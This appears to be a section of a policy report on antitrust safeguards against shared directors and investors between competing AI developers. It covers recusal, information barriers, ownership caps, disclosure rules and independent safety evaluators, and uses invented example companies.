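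The table gives the likely effect of each safeguard on what passes along a link:

| Safeguard | Practices | Incentives | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recusal | Partly blocks them | No change | Blocks some of it |
| Information barrier | Blocks them, unless it exempts safety | No change | Blocks it if people obey |
| Observer instead of director | Removes the vote, not the voice | No change | Little change |
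| Non-voting stock | Removes the vote | No change | No change |
| Ownership cap | Little change | Weakens them | Little change |
| Limits on information rights | Little change | No change | Blocks one route |
| Resignation | Ends the director's influence | No change if the investor keeps its shares | Blocks only new information |

### Recusal and resignation

A recused director leaves the meeting, and receives no papers, when the board discusses a subject on which the director's two companies compete. A 1996 FTC order, described in CPI Antitrust Chronicle, required this of anyone who was a director of both the defence company Lockheed Martin and the satellite company Loral Space. The order also barred these directors from telling anyone at Lockheed Martin about Loral Space's confidential space business, and required Lockheed Martin to make decisions about space and strategic missiles without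 them.

Recusal works well for companies that compete in only a small part of their business. At Alder and Birch, the two invented developers, almost everything the boards discuss depends on the next model, so recusal would keep Ms Ortiz out of most of each meeting. She would still remember Alder's plans when she voted on something apparently harmless, such as Birch's budget for computing power. Even asking her to leave can reveal information. If Birch's chair does so before a discussion of video models, she learns that Birch may be planning a video model. And if she has to leave whenever Birch discusses a release, she cannot recommend a delay like the one that went well at Alder.

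Recusal does not make an illegal interlock legal, because Section 8 requires no proof of harm. Lawyers writing in CPI Antitrust Chronicle recommend it mainly for interlocks that the law exempts and for the one-year grace period, where recusal makes an accusation of collusion harder to support.

Resignation ends a director's vote and access to new board papers, but the director still knows everything they learned while serving. Miles and colleagues point out that resignation is also a weak deterrent, because the company keeps whatever it gained before the resignation.

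### Do information barriers work?

Heron, the invented venture firm, has partners on both boards. An information barrier between those partners could help it keep secrets and fight a deputization case. In 1981 the United Auto Workers union asked the FTC about having directors on two boards. The FTC concluded that the directors would not count as representatives of the same body, partly because one would act independently and keep confidential information from the union and its other director.

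Investment firms have a commercial reason to dislike barriers, since they often promise clients that they will combine what they learn. Private Equity Law Report (2020) quotes the lawyer Stephanie Berdik on a typical sales pitch, in which a fund manager offers to use knowledge from its private equity business when it makes loans.

The private equity firm Ares shows how a barrier can fail when one person works on both sides of it. In 2016 Ares invested several hundred million dollars in a public company and put a senior employee on its board. The employee continued to help decide Ares's trades in the company's shares. After receiving potentially important private information, including news of changes in senior management, Ares bought more than a million shares, 17% of those available to the public. Its compliance staff had not asked enough about what the employee and his team knew, according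 to an announcement by the SEC, the American securities regulator, *Private Equity Firm Ares Management LLC Charged With Compliance Failures* (2020). The SEC charged Ares over its weak procedures, not insider trading, and Ares paid $1 million without admitting the findings.

The evidence from banks is more systematic. A company that borrows from a bank has to share private information with it, and European law forbids the bank from trading on that information. The bank may still trade the borrower's shares if a barrier keeps the information from its traders. Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber (2023), in *Know Your Customer*, tested these barriers using German records of 168 million trades made around nearly 40,000 company announcements and other events.

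The banks traded on the right side of the market both before and after an event 25.7% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random trading. A bank's chance of doing this rose by 6.2 percentage points when it was lending to the company and the news came as a surprise. Each lending relationship brought in roughly €400,000 of extra trading profit per quarter. The advantage disappeared as soon as the lending ended, so expertise in the borrower's industry does not explain it well.

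Haselmann and colleagues could not observe conversations inside the banks, but they found signs that some information travelled through risk management. Banking rules require a central unit to know about all of a bank's large exposures, so it sees information from both sides of the barrier. If this unit learns that a borrower is in trouble and lowers the limit on how many of the borrower's shares the traders may hold, the traders can guess why.

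*China Walls*, a draft by Lee, Nathan and Wang (2024), offers more encouraging evidence on information barriers. It uses about 20 million trades in the Israeli shekel between January 2019 and March 2024. When a bank's dealers made an unusually large trade, the bank's own investment funds, which were behind a barrier, did not trade more than unrelated funds did. But funds at the same bank with no barrier between them reacted strongly to each other's large trades. The barrier therefore seems to have stopped information that would otherwise have spread.

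The two studies cover different markets and years. Lee and colleagues suggest that the German data, from 2012 to 2017, may predate the full effect of the rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. They also list eight earlier studies that found breaches and one that did not, none of which used data from after 2013. Regulators can now fine a bank for a weak barrier without showing that anyone misused information. Typical barriers include separate entrances, soundproofing and recorded communications.

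Few venture firms would accept such conditions, and a firm with a dozen partners would struggle to operate if half of them could not discuss its main investments with the rest. Compliance would also be harder to check than at banks, where researchers detected leaks from trading records, because a hint about a training method leaves no such record.

AI developers that raise money from dozens of investors could also reduce the risk of investors misusing confidential information by giving most of them only financial results. Acharya and Johnson's *More Insiders, More Insider Trading* found more suspicious trading before private equity takeovers were announced when more investors and lenders were helping to pay for the deal.

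### Limits on votes, shares and contracts

Replacing a director with an observer removes a vote but changes little else. Miles and colleagues cite work by Mark Lemley and Matthew Wansley on large companies that fund start-ups. Employees whom a funder places on a start-up's board, even as advisers, can steer the start-up away from competing with the funder and pass information back to it.

Non-voting stock limits an investor's control but leaves the profit motive, which a cap on ownership would weaken. In the earlier pricing example, cutting Alder's stake from 13.4% to 5% would shrink the effect from a cost increase of 1.6% of the price to 0.6%. To reduce its stake in Anthropic to 5%, Google would have to sell shares worth about $92 billion at the offering price.

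A cap must also count everything that can turn into shares, such as Amazon's convertible notes. It would not limit an investor's power as a supplier of computing.

Any measure that makes competitors care less about each other's success may also make them race harder. In the earlier model of a race between two teams, capping mutual stakes at 5% instead of 13.4% would raise the risk of disaster from 42.3% to 47.4%. Miles and colleagues mention a proposal by Ian Ayres, Scott Hemphill and Abraham Wickelgren that would go further and sometimes make competitors bet against each other's shares. This might lower prices, but if each team's bet were equivalent to a negative stake of 13.4%, the risk in the model would rise to 55.9%. The figures are only illustrative, but a regulator that cares about both prices and safety could not assume that the smallest stake is always best.

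Limits on information rights work only if they cover every contract between the companies, including those for cloud computing. An information barrier inside the supplier would be more useful. In 2010 the FTC made Coca-Cola and PepsiCo restrict which employees could see confidential information from Dr Pepper Snapple, a competitor whose drinks their bottling businesses also handled. Google could similarly stop its cloud staff from sharing what they know about Anthropic with the people who develop Gemini. But somebody at Google has to divide scarce chips between Gemini and Anthropic, and that person can see information from both sides of the barrier, like the German banks' risk managers.

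### Disclosure before an appointment

Private companies do not have to announce their directors, so the authorities often learn about an interlock by chance. Miles and colleagues want companies to report a possible interlock to the FTC or the Justice Department before the director joins the board. The appointment would not take effect during a waiting period unless the government approved it. The rule might cover only large companies or highly innovative industries. Officials could also allow an interlock where experts are scarce and collusion is unlikely.

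Yaron Nili, who counted shared directors at large public companies, has proposed a milder version in which companies that want certainty could ask for approval. This would help careful companies, but a company that expected a refusal would have no reason to ask.

Both versions depend on companies knowing who their competitors are. Public companies describe their competition in their annual reports, but CPI Antitrust Chronicle shows that these descriptions vary widely. Airbnb named dozens of companies, including Google and Marriott, while the dating service Bumble named none. A disclosure rule based on such lists would reward companies for being vague. For AI, it might be simpler to require every large developer to report all other posts held by its directors and board observers, and let officials decide which companies compete.

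The United States briefly had a narrower disclosure rule. From February 2025, buyers had to report overlapping officers and directors and overlapping minority holdings on the form that companies file before large mergers and share purchases, according to the law firm BCLP. The FTC estimated that the new form raised average preparation time from 37 hours to 105, Mondaq reports.

Early in 2026 Judge Jeremy Kernodle, who is also hearing the coal case against BlackRock, struck down the whole form. He found that the FTC had not shown that the form's benefits justified its costs, and could not name one past deal that the new form would have caught and the old one missed (Mondaq). On 19 March an appeals court refused to keep the form in force while the FTC appealed (Cleary Gottlieb's *The Old HSR Form is Back (For Now)*, 2026). Buyers therefore no longer have to list officers and directors (Paul,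 Weiss), though the FTC said it would accept either form for now (Milbank's *Just Like That*, 2026).

Even if the FTC wins its appeal, the form will be a poor substitute for reporting board appointments because it applies only when there is a deal to report. Miles and colleagues add that it would miss directors who join later and investment firms represented by different people on two boards.

### Wider bans and tougher penalties

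Miles and colleagues also want courts to move towards treating investor-level interlocks as automatically illegal, so that the government would not have to prove how each investment firm instructs its partners. Their case is strongest when the firm has invested in both companies, as it had in 56.8% of the investor-level interlocks they found.

The second extension would cover likely future competitors, such as a start-up that has not launched its product or one that still gives it away. However, developers of general-purpose models can enter almost any software market, so a broad rule could keep AI executives off most software companies' boards. The antitrust scholars Phillip Areeda and Herbert Hovenkamp suggest a narrower rule for directors of a dominant company who also sit on the board of a small or new rival. It would be easier to apply, though officials would still have to decide which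 developers are dominant.

The main objection to wider bans is that young companies would lose experienced directors. Research that Miles and colleagues cite finds that smaller companies gain more than large ones from directors who sit on several boards. But a study of Italian high-tech companies found that industry expertise encouraged investment in innovation only up to a point, and discouraged it beyond that. A start-up may therefore need one or two experts, who could be retired executives or academics with no tie to a competitor.

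Nili would enforce the ban only in concentrated industries, so companies in other industries could keep such directors. Miles and colleagues object that antitrust law should act before an industry becomes concentrated, because it can do little afterwards. The choice may hardly matter for the largest AI developers, since there are so few of them that either rule would probably apply.

A ban on seats also leaves investors with other means of influence. Heron could withdraw both partners and still call the founders every week or refuse to fund the next round, as venture firms did with lagging drug projects. This would be worse in one respect, because a director owes the company a duty of loyalty and an informal adviser usually does not.

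The last proposal from Miles and colleagues would not need a new law. When competitors act suspiciously alike, courts could treat an interlock as evidence that they had an opportunity to collude. Collusion carries fines of up to $1 million for a person and $100 million for a company, or twice the gain from the crime. The risk of these fines would give companies a much stronger reason to avoid interlocks than the threat of a director's resignation.

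Some evidence supports this inference. Gopalan and colleagues, who studied profits after companies formed board links, also found that competitors linked through a third company's board were three times as likely to be convicted of collusion as unlinked ones. But a link shows only that people could have colluded. The inference would be especially weak if courts extended it from board seats to small shareholdings, because so many AI developers share an investor that having one in common could not show which of them had colluded.

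### An evaluator instead of a shared director

Developers can learn about safety from each other's work without relying on someone who also knows a company's prices and plans. An independent evaluator such as METR can test models for several developers, and a standards body can publish methods for all of them.

| | Shared director | Independent evaluator | Standards body |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it sees | Strategy, budgets and the test results that managers report | The model and its test results | Methods that developers and experts submit |
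| To whom it answers | Both companies, with a duty of loyalty to each | The developer that hires it, or a government | Its members, or the authority that set it up |
| What it may pass on | Almost nothing confidential without consent | Whatever its contract or the law allows | The published standard |
| Power over a release | A vote at each company | None, unless a contract or law grants it | None, unless a contract or law adopts the standard |

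A shared director would often breach confidentiality by describing one company's safety test to the other, but an evaluator can agree in advance on what it may share. Its contract with one developer, Alder, could let it reuse a test for hacking ability but forbid it from revealing how Alder's model performed. Another developer, Birch, would then get the test without learning what Alder's model can do or how Alder trained it.

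Some information could still leak. If the evaluator offers Birch a new hacking test a week after visiting Alder, Birch may guess what the evaluator found at Alder. Giving every developer the same tests on a fixed schedule would reveal less.

The larger danger is that one organisation would see the unreleased models of several competitors. Like a bank's risk unit, it would have access to information on all sides of the barriers between them, and its staff would be valuable recruits for any developer. It could reduce the risk by using separate teams, owning no shares in developers and making employees wait before joining a developer. It could also run its tests on the developer's own machines, so it never holds the model's weights.

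An evaluator that is independent of Alder's investors may still rely on Alder's fees. It may then hesitate to report a bad result, and Alder could look for a more lenient evaluator. Public funding would remove that pressure, but a government evaluator needs either legal powers or the developer's consent to see an unreleased model.

Antitrust law applies to these bodies too. Courts treat trade association meetings and shared consultants as possible opportunities to collude, so an evaluator should not tell one developer when another plans to release a model. A standards body is safer if it publishes its methods and admits small developers, which might otherwise face rules written by their largest competitors.

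An evaluator also lacks a director's vote to use when managers want to ignore a bad result. A developer could make up for this by letting the evaluator report directly to its board and filling that board with people who have no ties to competitors.
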